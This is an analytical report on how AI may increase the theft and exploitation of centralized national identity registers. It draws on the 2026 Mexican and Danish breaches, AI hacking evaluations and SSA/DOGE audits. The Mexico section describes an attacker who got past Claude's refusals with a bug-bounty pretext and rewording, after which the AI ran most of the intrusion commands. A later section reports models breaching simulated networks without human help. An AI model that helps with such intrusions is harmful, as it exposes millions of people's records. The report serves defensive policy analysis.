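# AI and the Exploitation Risk of Centralized National Identity Data

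## Identity registers, centralization and the threat model

An identity register is a state database that records who people are. Examples include civil registers of births and deaths, national ID databases and the master files behind social security numbers. States use them to collect tax, pay pensions, draw up voter lists and issue passports, and a person missing from them may struggle to open a bank account or enrol in school. Over the past half-century many governments have centralized these registers. Centralization means joining or copying identity records that separate offices once held, or opening them to bulk search from one point.

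Centralizing identity records makes them more useful to administrators, and also to anyone who wants to exploit them. Martin (2026), in *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*, lists earlier breaches on the scale of a whole population in Israel (2006), Turkey (2016), India (2018) and Argentina (2021). All four predate today's AI systems, so theft on this scale does not depend on AI. The open question is whether AI makes the records easier to steal, easier to use against the people in them, or both.

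### What the registers hold

The United Nations Statistics Division's *Implementation of the United Nations Legal Identity Agenda* defines civil registration as the "continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal recording" of births, deaths, marriages and similar events. Each entry in a civil register records an event and its date, and serves mainly as the basis for a certificate.

Advocacy Incubator's *Population Register* (2022), a chapter on what the law in this area should cover, describes a population register as a computerized database with a separate record for each resident, which draws on civil registration, the national ID system and other state databases. Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) is unusually detailed. *The Danish Civil Registration System* (Pedersen, Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2006) lists name, sex, date and place of birth, citizenship, address, whether the person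 is alive, the CPR numbers of parents and spouses, and another 150 variables. The register keeps old addresses and marriages, as well as the records of people who have died or emigrated. In November 2005 it covered 8.2 million people, of whom 5.4 million were alive and living in Denmark, and by 2026 it covered about 11 million in a country of just over six million. Since each record points to the records of relatives, a copy of the register also reveals family relationships, and researchers use it to find siblings by looking for people with the same mother.

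An ID number database may hold only a number, a name and a birth date. It issues identifiers, numbers that each stand for one person across many systems, such as the Social Security number in the United States, the CPR number in Denmark and the Aadhaar number in India. Most of the valuable data is in other organizations' files. The US tax service, state motor vehicle agencies, banks and credit reporting companies all keep records under the Social Security number, according to the Social Security Administration's *Identity Theft and Your Social Security Number*. A shared number makes it easy to link records about one person from several sources. Every Danish national register uses the CPR number, and Pedersen and colleagues describe research databases that attach psychiatric admissions, cancer diagnoses, fertility treatment, income and education to the individuals in the CPR. These linked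 records are valuable to epidemiologists and would also be valuable to a blackmailer.

A biometric database adds measurements of the body. India's Aadhaar scheme had 1.3 billion entries when U4's *Biometric data putting people at risk in the name of anti-corruption* described it, with fingerprints, iris scans and a facial image alongside the demographic data. Matching software usually converts each image into a biometric template, a string of numbers, and compares the templates instead of the images. NIST, the US standards institute, once said in a bulletin that nobody could reconstruct the original sample from what the system stores. If that is wrong, the theft of a template database is nearly as harmful as the theft of the images.

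The types overlap in practice. The CPR is both a population register and the source of the national number, and Aadhaar combines a number with biometrics.

### Authentication and identification

Authentication checks that a person is who they claim to be. It is a one-to-one comparison. For example, a traveller at a passport gate claims a name, and the gate compares their face with one stored reference. Identification finds who a person is by searching the whole register. It is a one-to-many comparison, which the glossary in NIST's *One to Many* describes as comparing the submitted sample with all enrolled identities. Police who compare a face from a street camera with every ID photo in the country are doing identification, and they can do this only if somebody has put the photos in one searchable place.

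Identification is also harder than verification. IEEE's *Biometric identification* explains that each extra record is another chance for a coincidental match. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, an impostor who claims one particular name has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Searching a stranger's face against 8.8 million records with the same software would produce about nine false matches on average.

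Much identity fraud depends on organisations confusing identifiers with authentication. Offices use an identifier to find a person's record. Knowing the number doesn't prove that a caller is that person, yet organisations have long accepted it as proof. In October 2026, after the CPR breach, a Danish agency told companies to stop doing this (B.T., *Styrelse*, 2026). The minister responsible, Christina Egelund, went further in November, saying that Danes must get used to the CPR number not being private and must prove who they are by other means, such as the national digital login MitID (quoted in Frølich, *Bekræfter nyt CPR-læk*, 2026).

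### Three forms of centralization

The most familiar form of centralization is joining separate registers into one. From 1924, Danish municipalities registered families by hand on index cards, and each kept the cards for its own residents. Anyone who wanted data on the whole country would have had to visit every municipality. In April 1968, one electronic system replaced the cards.

Copying identity data creates a second target. In 2015, a delivery error put two unencrypted CDs in the hands of a Chinese visa office in Copenhagen. The discs held CPR data on over five million people. The authorities said at the time that they had no evidence that the data had been copied or leaked. Old backups pose the same problem. The Danish Ministry of Immigration and Integration's *Communication of a personal data breach* describes backups without adequate restrictions, so some of a supplier's employees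 could access them. According to the ministry, this access did not allow a broad search by name or CPR number. That limit reduces the risk because unindexed files are far less useful to a thief than a database, but it would offer less protection against software that could read and sort loose files cheaply.

The last form, opening a register to bulk search, only requires letting more parties query the existing database. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Interior's *Executive Order on the Civil Registration System Act* (2013), an English translation of the Danish statute, includes among the register's purposes disclosing information to public authorities and to private parties with a legitimate interest. Companies, associations and foundations can buy data from the register, according to NCRR's *The Danish Civil Registration System (CPR)*. In 2026 intruders used one company's lawful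 access to reach the records of 8.8 million people.

Having a register does not automatically lead to any of this. The United Nations Statistics Division notes that some countries run a federated population register, in which each region keeps its own and the regions exchange updates under agreed rules. In the model it recommends, linking the population register to, say, a health ministry's list lets either side confirm a detail without "a free flow of complete information". A thief would get much less from a system that only confirms whether a birth date is correct than from one that returns the whole record.

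### The reasons governments give

Accuracy is usually the first argument for centralized identity registers. A unique number that a state assigns at birth and retires at death prevents duplicate records and lets officials check one register against another. In Denmark, when residents request a certificate, officials compare the CPR entry with the parish register and correct any errors, so the data becomes more accurate with use.

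Fraud control is the second argument, and some evidence supports it. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, judges that Aadhaar has "undoubtedly" helped the Indian government to reduce identity fraud and corruption in welfare, but adds that civil servants can misuse the same data. Privacy International's *Understanding Identity Systems Part 3* describes people losing benefits they are entitled to when the biometric check fails, and cites reports that this has led to deaths from starvation in India.

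Centralization can also save money, because an agency that can query a central register does not have to collect and clean the same details itself. The United Nations Statistics Division concludes that a tax office or school authority with access to a reliable central source can limit its own files to the items that the law requires for its purpose. Critics of centralization should take this seriously, because it could mean fewer full copies of everybody's details. That works only if the agencies delete their copies, and the Danish backups show how long old copies can remain.

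The same guidelines warn that a single number used across all databases allows "comprehensive profiling". They recommend encoding the number so that systems can match records where the law permits, without the same number appearing in every database. People can rarely protect themselves by staying out of the register. A Danish resident who fails to report a new address within five days risks losing benefits, free health care and the tax card needed for paid work.

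### Who might exploit a register

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they start with and what they stand to gain. Three kinds of attacker matter for identity registers, and they require different defences.

Outside thieves start without permission to access the data. Privacy International calls a large identity database a tempting target and distinguishes the harms of removing, altering and adding data. Thieves can use removed data to commit fraud by impersonating real people. Invented entries, or a mix of real and invented details, create a synthetic identity, meaning a person who does not exist. Where a bank or agency checks faces remotely, thieves may also try an injection attack, feeding a fake image or video directly into the check instead of showing it to the camera.

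People with authorized access can misuse it without breaking in. They may be civil servants, a supplier's technicians or employees of a company with a search account. The Social Security Administration lists buying personal details from "inside" sources among the ordinary ways identity thieves get them. Outside thieves can also use an insider's account. Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told Martin that a compromised account at one supplier can turn a legitimate connection into a massive exposure. The thief's activity looks like the supplier's own, so defenses against break-ins don't stop it.

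The state itself can use the data for a new purpose. Calling it an attacker is awkward, since it holds the records lawfully and will often believe that the new use is lawful too. The principle of purpose limitation bars an authority from using data gathered for one purpose for an unrelated one. Plaintiffs including the League of Women Voters argue that the US government broke the Privacy Act of 1974 when it fed Social Security citizenship data into SAVE, a tool built for checking immigrants' entitlements. Some new purposes are benign. Denmark set up the CPR in 1968 chiefly to collect tax, and separate legislation later allowed medical research. The United Nations Statistics Division holds that the state must show that each act of collecting, sharing or merging identity data has a legitimate objective and is necessary and proportionate.

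### Why the data keeps its value

A bank can replace a stolen card within days and make the old number worthless, but nobody can replace a person's birth date, parentage or fingerprints. Although addresses go out of date, much of the data in an identity register will still be accurate thirty years after a theft, so a thief can wait to use it.

A state could in principle replace a person's identity number, but it rarely does. The Social Security Administration's *Can I change my Social Security number?* limits replacement to a handful of cases, including harassment, two people using one number, and identity theft that still harms the victim after they have tried to repair the damage. A lost or stolen card is not enough without evidence that somebody is using the number. The agency also warns that a new number "probably won't solve all your problems". Tax offices and banks still have files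 under the old one, and a person with a new number and no credit history may find it harder to borrow.

As of 2013, Danish law provided for a new CPR number when the information in the old one was wrong. After the 2026 breach, B.T.'s *Minister efter orientering* (2026) reported, Egelund said only that it was too early to tell whether anyone would get a new number. Replacing a leaked number would change only the last four of its ten digits, because the first six are the holder's date of birth, and the register keeps a record of the old number.

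### What it costs to exploit everyone

A stolen register contains records on millions of people, most of whom are protected because exploiting their data is not worth hours of a criminal's time. Let N be the number of stolen records, p the chance that an attempt on any one record succeeds, v the gain from a success and c the cost of one attempt. Trying every record brings in N × p × v on average and costs N × c, so the protection fails when p × v is greater than c and the total profit also covers the cost of stealing the records.

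The figures below are invented for illustration, except for the 8.8 million. If the success rate p is 0.1% and the value of each success v is $500, 8.8 million attempts would gross $4.4 million, and the break-even cost would be 50 cents per attempt.

| Case | Records tried | p | c | Gross | Cost of trying | Net, before the cost of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, expensive attempts | 8.8 million | 0.1% | $1 | $4.4 million | $8.8 million | −$4.4 million |
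| Only the likeliest victims | 100,000 | 1% | $1 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Everyone, cheap attempts | 8.8 million | 0.1% | $0.05 | $4.4 million | $440,000 | $3.96 million |
| Everyone, cheap attempts, stolen data less useful | 8.8 million | 0.01% | $0.05 | $440,000 | $440,000 | $0 |

If each attempt costs $1, a thief who targets everyone loses money and so has to choose targets. Register data helps with this because it includes age, address and family. If each attempt costs 5 cents, the thief no longer needs to choose, and people who were not worth targeting at $1 become worth an attempt. This model is crude because it assumes the same probability of success (p) and payoff (v) for everyone. It also ignores the likelihood that banks would notice a wave of fraud and tighten their checks, which would lower p over time.

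Defenders can change the same quantities. Egelund's advice to stop treating the CPR number as a secret is meant to lower p, and in the table a tenfold cut in p eliminates the profit. Data minimization means collecting, holding and disclosing no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. It reduces N and leaves less in each record. One technique is selective disclosure, which lets a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest of the record.

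The formula fits outside thieves best. The theft costs an insider almost nothing, and a government pays nothing and is not seeking $500 per person. But examining a whole population also costs a government money for each person, and for most of history clerks' wages kept that cost high.

AI can reduce the work of both stealing identity records and exploiting them. It can help attackers find a way into a register or extract its data, and then do tasks for each record that used to take a person's time, such as writing a letter or holding a phone call. The following sections cover whether it has done so in practice, beginning with the theft.

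## How AI helps attackers take data out of a register

Two recent thefts show how AI helps attackers copy a register. In Mexico, according to the Israeli security company Gambit Security, an attacker broke into nine government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, with an AI system running most of the commands. In Denmark, in September 2026, someone with a leaked password copied most of the CPR through a two-person company's account, using a program that AI apparently wrote. There was much less for AI to do in Denmark because the attacker only had to log in, whereas the attacker in Mexico had to break into networks.

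### Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026

Gambit came across the Mexican case while testing ways to watch attackers online. The attacker had left material in public view, including long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's first report on the findings in February 2026, and Gambit published a technical report in April. Most of the public evidence comes from this material, which is good evidence of what the attacker asked for and what the AI did, but weaker evidence of how much data left the agencies' servers.

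The attacker prepared in November, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the technical report. The work began in late December with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes programs and runs commands on a computer. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organization pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Claude refused an instruction to delete logs, replying, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then changed approach and got past the refusal. SOCRadar reports that forty minutes after Claude first refused, the attacker was running code on a live server at the SAT, Mexico's federal tax authority. Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign, and the attacker reworded them.

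Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands in the break-in. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands on the victims' machines over 34 sessions, or about five per prompt. Claude also explained unfamiliar systems when the attacker got stuck, so the attacker did not need to know them beforehand.

The attacker used a custom program to collect data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and send it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 structured reports. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes these as reports on the stolen data. SOCRadar and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* say more specifically that the reports covered how the servers were set up and which passwords and keys they held. By that account, the model was mainly mapping the network,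 not reading taxpayers' files. Intruders normally have to do this slow reading themselves. If a skilled person needed half an hour per report (an invented figure), the work would take about 1,300 hours, or 32 working weeks.

The attacker also kept asking Claude where else government identities might be stored, according to Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer. "They were trying to compromise every government identity they possibly could," he said in the Claims Journal article. His account suggests that some of the later break-ins were opportunistic.

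At the tax authority, the attacker did more than copy data. SOCRadar describes a live connection that pulled taxpayer data from several official sources on request, and a system that used the data to forge tax certificates. Unlike a copy, a live connection provides current data until somebody closes it. According to Live Science, Simpson also warned that someone with this much access could have destroyed the data.

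### How much the Mexican attacker took

SOCRadar breaks down Gambit's figures by organization:

| Organization | What the attacker reportedly took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records, millions of population registry entries |
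| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National Electoral Institute (INE) | 13,800 voter card records, with tens of millions more estimated to be within reach |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bid records |
| Tamaulipas state | Control of the system that manages staff accounts |
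| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

The smallest categories may be the most dangerous for the people in them. A list of 17,000 domestic violence victims could be far more useful to a violent ex-partner than a list of 195 million taxpayers.

Mexico has about 130 million people, so 195 million taxpayer records cannot mean 195 million living taxpayers. Tax registers also list companies, may keep records of people who have died, and sometimes hold several entries for one taxpayer. Any of these could account for the excess. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, called the records "195 million identities", but the count does not support that description.

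The civil registry figure is less reliable. Live Science quotes Sela's report as listing "295 civil records", while SOCRadar and Hackread, working from the same research, both give about 220 million for Mexico City alone. Neighboring entries in the list run to millions, so somebody probably dropped the word "million" after 295. That would still leave a gap of 75 million, which might be civil records from other places or another error. Even 220 million is a lot for a city of about nine million people. A civil register has an entry for each event and keeps records of the dead, but this would be about 24 entries per current resident.

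In February, Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Divided among 195 million tax records and 220 million civil ones, that comes to about 360 bytes per record, which is enough for a name, a number, a date and an address, but far too little for a scanned birth certificate. The counts are therefore possible if the attacker took plain text out of databases. However, Hackread writes that the hacker "accessed" the taxpayer records, and SOCRadar writes that the hacker "exfiltrated" them, meaning copied them out. An attacker who can query a table of 195 million rows has access to all of them but may not have copied any.

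Other details changed between February and April. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gave Gambit's count as ten government agencies and a financial institution, but the count later fell to nine organizations. The first reports described about a month of activity, and later ones about seven weeks. Live Science describes a small group of hackers, while Hackread describes one person.

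### What the agencies and the AI companies answered

Gambit sells security, and it published its findings alongside an announcement that it had raised $61 million, so it had a commercial reason to make the story big.

Mexican authorities mostly denied the breaches. The electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorized access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied a breach of its own systems and said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority did not immediately answer Bloomberg, but SC Media reports that it also dismissed the claim. The national digital agency did not comment on the breaches but said cybersecurity was a priority. Officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though it is unclear whether they meant this case. The denials carry limited weight because agencies have reason to deny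 losing a voter list or a tax file, and an agency that keeps poor access records could look honestly and find nothing.

The AI companies' answers are more informative, because neither had anything to gain from confirming the story. An Anthropic representative said that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative also said that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak got around its safeguards. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its usage policies and banned the accounts, and that its tools had refused to comply. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. It is only a guess, but the model may have refused requests that looked like hacking and answered those that looked like system administration, since describing what a server does is routine IT work.

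It therefore seems well established that somebody used Claude to attack Mexican government networks, but how many records they took, and from which agencies, is much less certain.

### Old weaknesses, less labor

The 20 exploits that Gambit recovered targeted 20 flaws already listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Some of the systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. According to Hackread, the researchers believe that the agencies did not update software or change passwords often enough. They also believe that simple steps, such as fixing old software and splitting up networks, could have stopped the hacker.

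The attack on the Monterrey water utility offers some support for this. The same attacker, using the same AI tools, broke in and took about 8,500 procurement and bid records, then tried several ways to spread through the network and failed. SOCRadar attributes this failure to better patching, better maintenance and more careful handling of passwords. One utility is weak evidence, and SOCRadar sells services that help customers find such weaknesses, but this is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison.

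In Mexico, AI mostly added labor. Government networks have contained unpatched servers for decades, but they were partly protected because few criminals had the time to work through hundreds of unfamiliar machines. With AI, one person, or a few, covered nine organizations in about seven weeks. When attacks take less labor, more targets become worth attacking, and more people become worth defrauding once the data is out.

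Claims Journal reports two other such cases. In November 2025 Anthropic said that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude into trying to hack 30 targets around the world, and that a few of the attempts succeeded. In February 2026 Amazon researchers said that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries. Firewalls are meant to keep intruders out, so each compromised one is a possible starting point for a theft like Mexico's.

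### Denmark, September 2026

The intruders in the Danish theft did not need a software flaw of this kind. They obtained names, addresses and CPR numbers through one company's lawful access, according to the register's October 5 announcement, *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (Det Centrale Personregister, 2026). The announcement says they did not obtain the names and addresses of people who had registered for protection.

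The company was Pays ApS, an IT firm on the island of Funen. B.T.'s *Den fynske it-virksomhed Pays er blevet udnyttet i CPR-sagen* (2026) reports that the firm's director confirmed this to the broadcaster TV 2. The day before, an anonymous person claiming to be the hacker had told the newspaper Politiken that the job had not been particularly difficult. According to B.T.'s *It-kriminel hævder at stå bag CPR-angreb* (2026), the person said they got in on September 11 using a former employee's leaked password, "123456". Politiken then found at least three Pays accounts with that password in the leaked data, one of them the administrator's.

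The person who claimed responsibility supported the claim by sharing a file of CPR numbers with Politiken, which passed it to Emil Hørning of the security company Defend Denmark. Hørning judged it likely that the hacker was telling the truth and had used the method described.

Pays was authorized to search the register, but *‘A deeply serious incident’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ministry's terms limit a company to a specified group of people it has individually identified in advance. A two-person company in a country of six million could not have 14 million customers, so the lookups were far outside those terms. Evidently the system did not enforce the terms during the lookups. The register checked that the requests came from Pays, but it could not identify who was using Pays's login.

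The theft was discovered through billing, because companies pay for every lookup. On the evening of Friday, October 2, staff at the office that runs the register were invoicing customers for September when they noticed the very large amount due from Pays. The ten days of lookups were already over. If the hacker's start date is right, they had ended around September 21, more than a week before anyone noticed. Police officers visited the company on Saturday evening to secure evidence. Egelund, the minister responsible, agreed that warning lights should have come on and said that the safeguards around this type of access had not been solid enough (reported in B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026)).

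Only the billing system exposed the theft, and nobody had designed it to detect theft. If the register had been free to search, or if Pays had paid a flat annual fee, the theft might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### The program that emptied the register

The hacker later gave Politiken the program's source code. The newspaper had interviewed the hacker in writing over an encrypted service and does not know who they are. Politiken's *Angrebet på 8,7 millioner cpr-numre var skabt af kunstig intelligens* (2026) describes the program as "vibecoded", which means that a person tells an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and the model writes it. Two experts examined the code, which is more than 40,000 characters long, for the newspaper and judged that AI had created it.

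Judging whether AI wrote a piece of code is partly a matter of style, and the experts saw only what the hacker chose to share. But a mistake in the program links it to the stolen data. The hacker says the AI-written code searched for people born in 1877 instead of 1977. The file that the hacker gave Politiken has no CPR numbers for people born in 1977, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). The search for 1877 would have found very little, because hardly anyone born that year was still alive when the register began in 1968. The mistake, which the hacker did not catch in time, seems to explain why the 1977 births are missing.

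The code can't have been very hard to write. It had to send requests through Pays's website, work through possible numbers and save the answers. Forty thousand characters is perhaps a thousand lines, and a competent programmer could have written something similar without AI in a few days at most. The alleged hacker denies having strong technical skills and told Politiken that any AI model launched in the past year or so could have done the job, but an anonymous criminal may have reasons to play down their ability. If the claim is true, AI replaced the programmer, the one skilled person this theft would otherwise have needed. The password, by the hacker's account, came from an old leak and not from AI.

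### The arithmetic of 14 million lookups

Officials told a press briefing that the Pays account made well over 14 million lookup attempts and that 8.8 million of them returned a record. Politiken gives the exact number in the program's haul as 8,749,975. The hit rate was therefore about

8.75 million ÷ 14 million ≈ 62%

or somewhat less, since there were "well over" 14 million attempts. With 15 million it would be 58%.

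Blind guessing would have succeeded far less often. The four digits after the birth date in a CPR number allow 10,000 possible endings for each date. If the register's 11 million records were spread evenly over 125 years of birth dates, or roughly 45,700 days, each date would have about 240 records. A random ending would then match a real record about 2.4% of the time.

The difference determines whether the theft is practical. At a 2.4% hit rate, collecting 8.75 million records takes about 365 million lookups. The September program made about 1.4 million a day, so it would have needed about 260 days instead of ten, long enough for several monthly invoices to go out.

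The register's announcement gives neither the number of lookups nor an explanation for the hit rate. A rate this high means that the program seldom tried numbers that belonged to nobody. The most likely reason is that CPR numbers are not random. Like many national identifiers, they follow published rules, and anyone who knows the rules can discard most impossible numbers before trying them. An older list of real numbers would have had the same effect. Either way, relying on the numbers being secret gave very little protection.

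The theft should have been easy to detect from these figures. The program ran about 16 lookups a second, day and night, for ten days, from the account of a two-person firm. More than five million of the lookups found nobody, far more than typing errors would explain if a company were checking its own customers' addresses. An alert on either the lookup rate or the number of failed lookups would probably have gone off on the first day, and a cap on the number of queries would have ended the theft even if nobody was watching.

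### The second Danish breach

A breach in November partly tested such an alert. On Thursday, November 26, the ministry announced that outsiders had obtained CPR data on another 11,000 people, as Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026) reports. The CPR office had discovered the breach that Monday. The ministry said that a new system for monitoring lookups, introduced after the October discovery, had stopped it.

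Euronews' *New Danish data breach hits 11,000 despite security upgrades* (2026) emphasizes that the upgrades failed to keep the intruders out, but they took only about one eight-hundredth as many records as were taken in September. At September's pace of roughly ten records a second, that would take about 18 minutes. The November intruders may have worked more slowly, and they may never have wanted the whole register, so the comparison can't prove that monitoring saved millions of records. It suggests that monitoring has to react within minutes to be of much use. Egelund promised in response to modernize the whole CPR system and tighten access requirements, while defending the principle that some information should be fairly easy to exchange.

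As far as the public knows, no ordinary login check stopped the attacker in the two Danish breaches or the Mexican one, a similarity that has little to do with AI. In Mexico, an outside company came across the attacker's own conversations by chance. The Danish breaches were discovered through an invoice and then through monitoring of lookups. The controls that would have helped most in September are old ones, such as closing a former employee's account, rejecting an obvious password and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

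### How able AI agents are at hacking by themselves

The best AI systems are already more capable than the ones used in these thefts. In Mexico, a person gave the AI an average of one instruction for every five commands it ran. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, show that the need for human direction is shrinking quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three out of ten attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The attacker in the Mexican breach started work before Opus 4.6 was released, and Anthropic described it as one of its latest models when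 the breach became public. So the Claude models used for most of the campaign probably could not have carried out a whole break-in without the attacker's guidance.

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

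This weakens the lesson from Monterrey. According to SOCRadar, the water utility there held out because it had fewer of the known flaws and stray passwords that the attacker was exploiting elsewhere. In the Zero Energy test, the models found attack paths that the institute had left open unintentionally. Patching still removes the easy routes, and an attacker who has to look for new ones needs a better model and more time. But an agency that relies on patching alone is now assuming that no undiscovered routes exist, and very few agencies could promise that.

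Safeguards on the models also matter, but they have limits. In Mexico, Claude's refusals delayed the attacker by 40 minutes at the start. Anthropic and OpenAI could at least ban the accounts because the models ran on the companies' own computers, but nobody can ban the user of a model that anyone can download and run. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months at hacking, and it later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps. If the 6-to-10-month lag still held, models as capable as GPT-6 Astra would be available to download during 2027.

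None of this would have made much difference to the Danish theft, for which a year-old model was reportedly good enough. With the right password, a better model could have avoided the 1877 mistake and perhaps spread its lookups over more weeks to keep the bill small. At a tenth of the speed, the theft would have taken 100 days and still put about 4 million lookups on each monthly invoice, an implausible number for a firm with two employees. Keeping it hidden would have required requesting records so slowly that copying the whole register took years.

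## What security audits and internal reviews have found

Auditors and whistleblowers can describe weaknesses that thefts have not exposed, sometimes before anyone exploits them. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has an unusually detailed public record of such weaknesses, but it mixes facts that the government has admitted in court with claims that the agency denies. Reviews in the European Union, India and Britain have found many of the same faults in very different systems.

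### The copy of Numident

Numident is the Social Security Administration's record of everyone who has been issued a Social Security number. It holds the information people give when they apply for a card: name, date and place of birth, citizenship, race and ethnicity, address, phone number, and their parents' names and Social Security numbers. The agency has issued more than 450 million numbers, so the file includes many people who have died.

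In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize federal technology, and some of its members took posts at the SSA. On August 26, 2025, the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, told Congress that DOGE members had put a live copy of Numident in a cloud environment they controlled. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), a letter from the nonprofit that represents Borges, uses internal emails and forms to trace the sequence of events.

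On June 10, 2025, a DOGE-affiliated employee asked for a cloud environment to hold Numident data, saying the project would improve how the agency exchanges data. Borges did not consider this dangerous if proper controls were in place. By the next day the team also wanted full administrative control. On June 12 a career official sent back a formal risk assessment that rated the request "very high" risk. The environment had no Authority to Operate, the approval a federal system needs before it handles real data. Its administrators would be able to open it to the public internet and install services not approved for government use. The assessment described the effect of unauthorized access to Numident as "catastrophic" and recommended using no real data in the project.

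On June 23 officials granted the team administrative control but held back the data until they understood how to monitor it. Two days later they asked a DOGE-affiliated adviser to authorize the transfer of live data, and the adviser did. On July 15 the agency's chief information officer, who had come from the DOGE team, signed a provisional authorization. In it, the officer stated that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and accepted all the risks.

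Borges claims that nobody independent could see who was using the data or what programs they ran on it, but does not claim that anyone stole it. Borges learned much of this from colleagues, but in August an employee in the chief information officer's department confirmed one important part in writing, that two of the officer's cloud accounts were self-administered and included both test and live environments.

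The agency rejected the complaint. A spokesperson quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (2025) said that the data was in "a long-standing environment used by SSA" and that all personal data had robust safeguards. This is partly compatible with Borges's description, because NPR's account, carried by Michigan Public (2025), places the copy in a private section of the agency's own cloud, and the June risk assessment treated that cloud as an extension of the agency's network. The dispute is over who controlled that section and whether anyone else was monitoring it.

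### What the government has admitted

On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department corrected statements it had made to a federal court in a lawsuit unions had brought over DOGE's access. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions, forwarded the notice to the appeals court. The notice mostly concerns March 2025, three months before the request for the cloud environment, and doesn't mention the Numident copy, so it doesn't confirm Borges's main claim. However, the department does concede several other failures in it.

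From March 7 to March 17, members of the DOGE team shared data through links on Cloudflare, an outside server that the agency had not approved for storing its data. The agency learned of this only in a review that began months later, and it cannot determine what the team shared or whether the data is still on the server. On March 12, the agency's chief information officer at the time swore that it monitored its network continuously and that no private or commercial servers had been integrated with its systems. The agency maintains that the statement was accurate, presumably because sharing files by link does not integrate a server.

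The government has admitted to the Cloudflare links but not to the later copy on Amazon's cloud described in the August letter to Congress. These are separate incidents, but some news coverage treated the Cloudflare admission as proof of what Borges had said. *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*, an account republished by the Office of Rep. Larson, reports that Borges had already named Cloudflare, although the August letter is about the Amazon copy.

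The notice also describes a March 3 email to the Department of Homeland Security, copied to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The email had an encrypted file attached, which the agency believes contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The agency cannot open the file and does not know whether the two people copied on the email received the password.

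A third admission is that one member of the DOGE team was still running searches on Numident until about 9:30 on the morning of March 24, although a court order of March 20 had barred the team from personal data. The Justice Department did not say how this was possible, but Borges's letter may explain it. The letter alleges that staff cut off the team's access on Friday, March 21, and that officials had it restored and widened for two DOGE employees that evening. Another member had a call center profile from April to June that gave access to personal data, and the agency doesn't know whether that person looked at any.

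The last admission involves an advocacy group that asked two DOGE team members to analyze voter rolls, hoping to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an SSA employee, outside the agency's procedures for exchanging data. The agency learned of the agreement eight months later, in November 2025, and has found no evidence that any Social Security data reached the group. Bisignano (2026), the agency's commissioner, repeated this in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, citing a review of emails by cybersecurity experts and forensic copies of the hardware involved. That is reasonable evidence about email and laptops, but weaker evidence about what may have left through an outside server that the agency can't inspect. The letter does not mention Cloudflare.

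### Later allegations

In March 2026, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general was investigating a complaint about a former DOGE software engineer. The engineer had allegedly told coworkers at a government contractor about having Numident and the Master Death File, the agency's list of people reported dead, with at least one of the two on a thumb drive. The agency called the story untrue, and a spokesperson quoted in WBHM's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* stressed that the newspaper had not been able to verify it. The data could fit on a cheap thumb drive, since 450 million records at 360 bytes each, roughly the record size in the Mexican thefts, would take up about 160 gigabytes.

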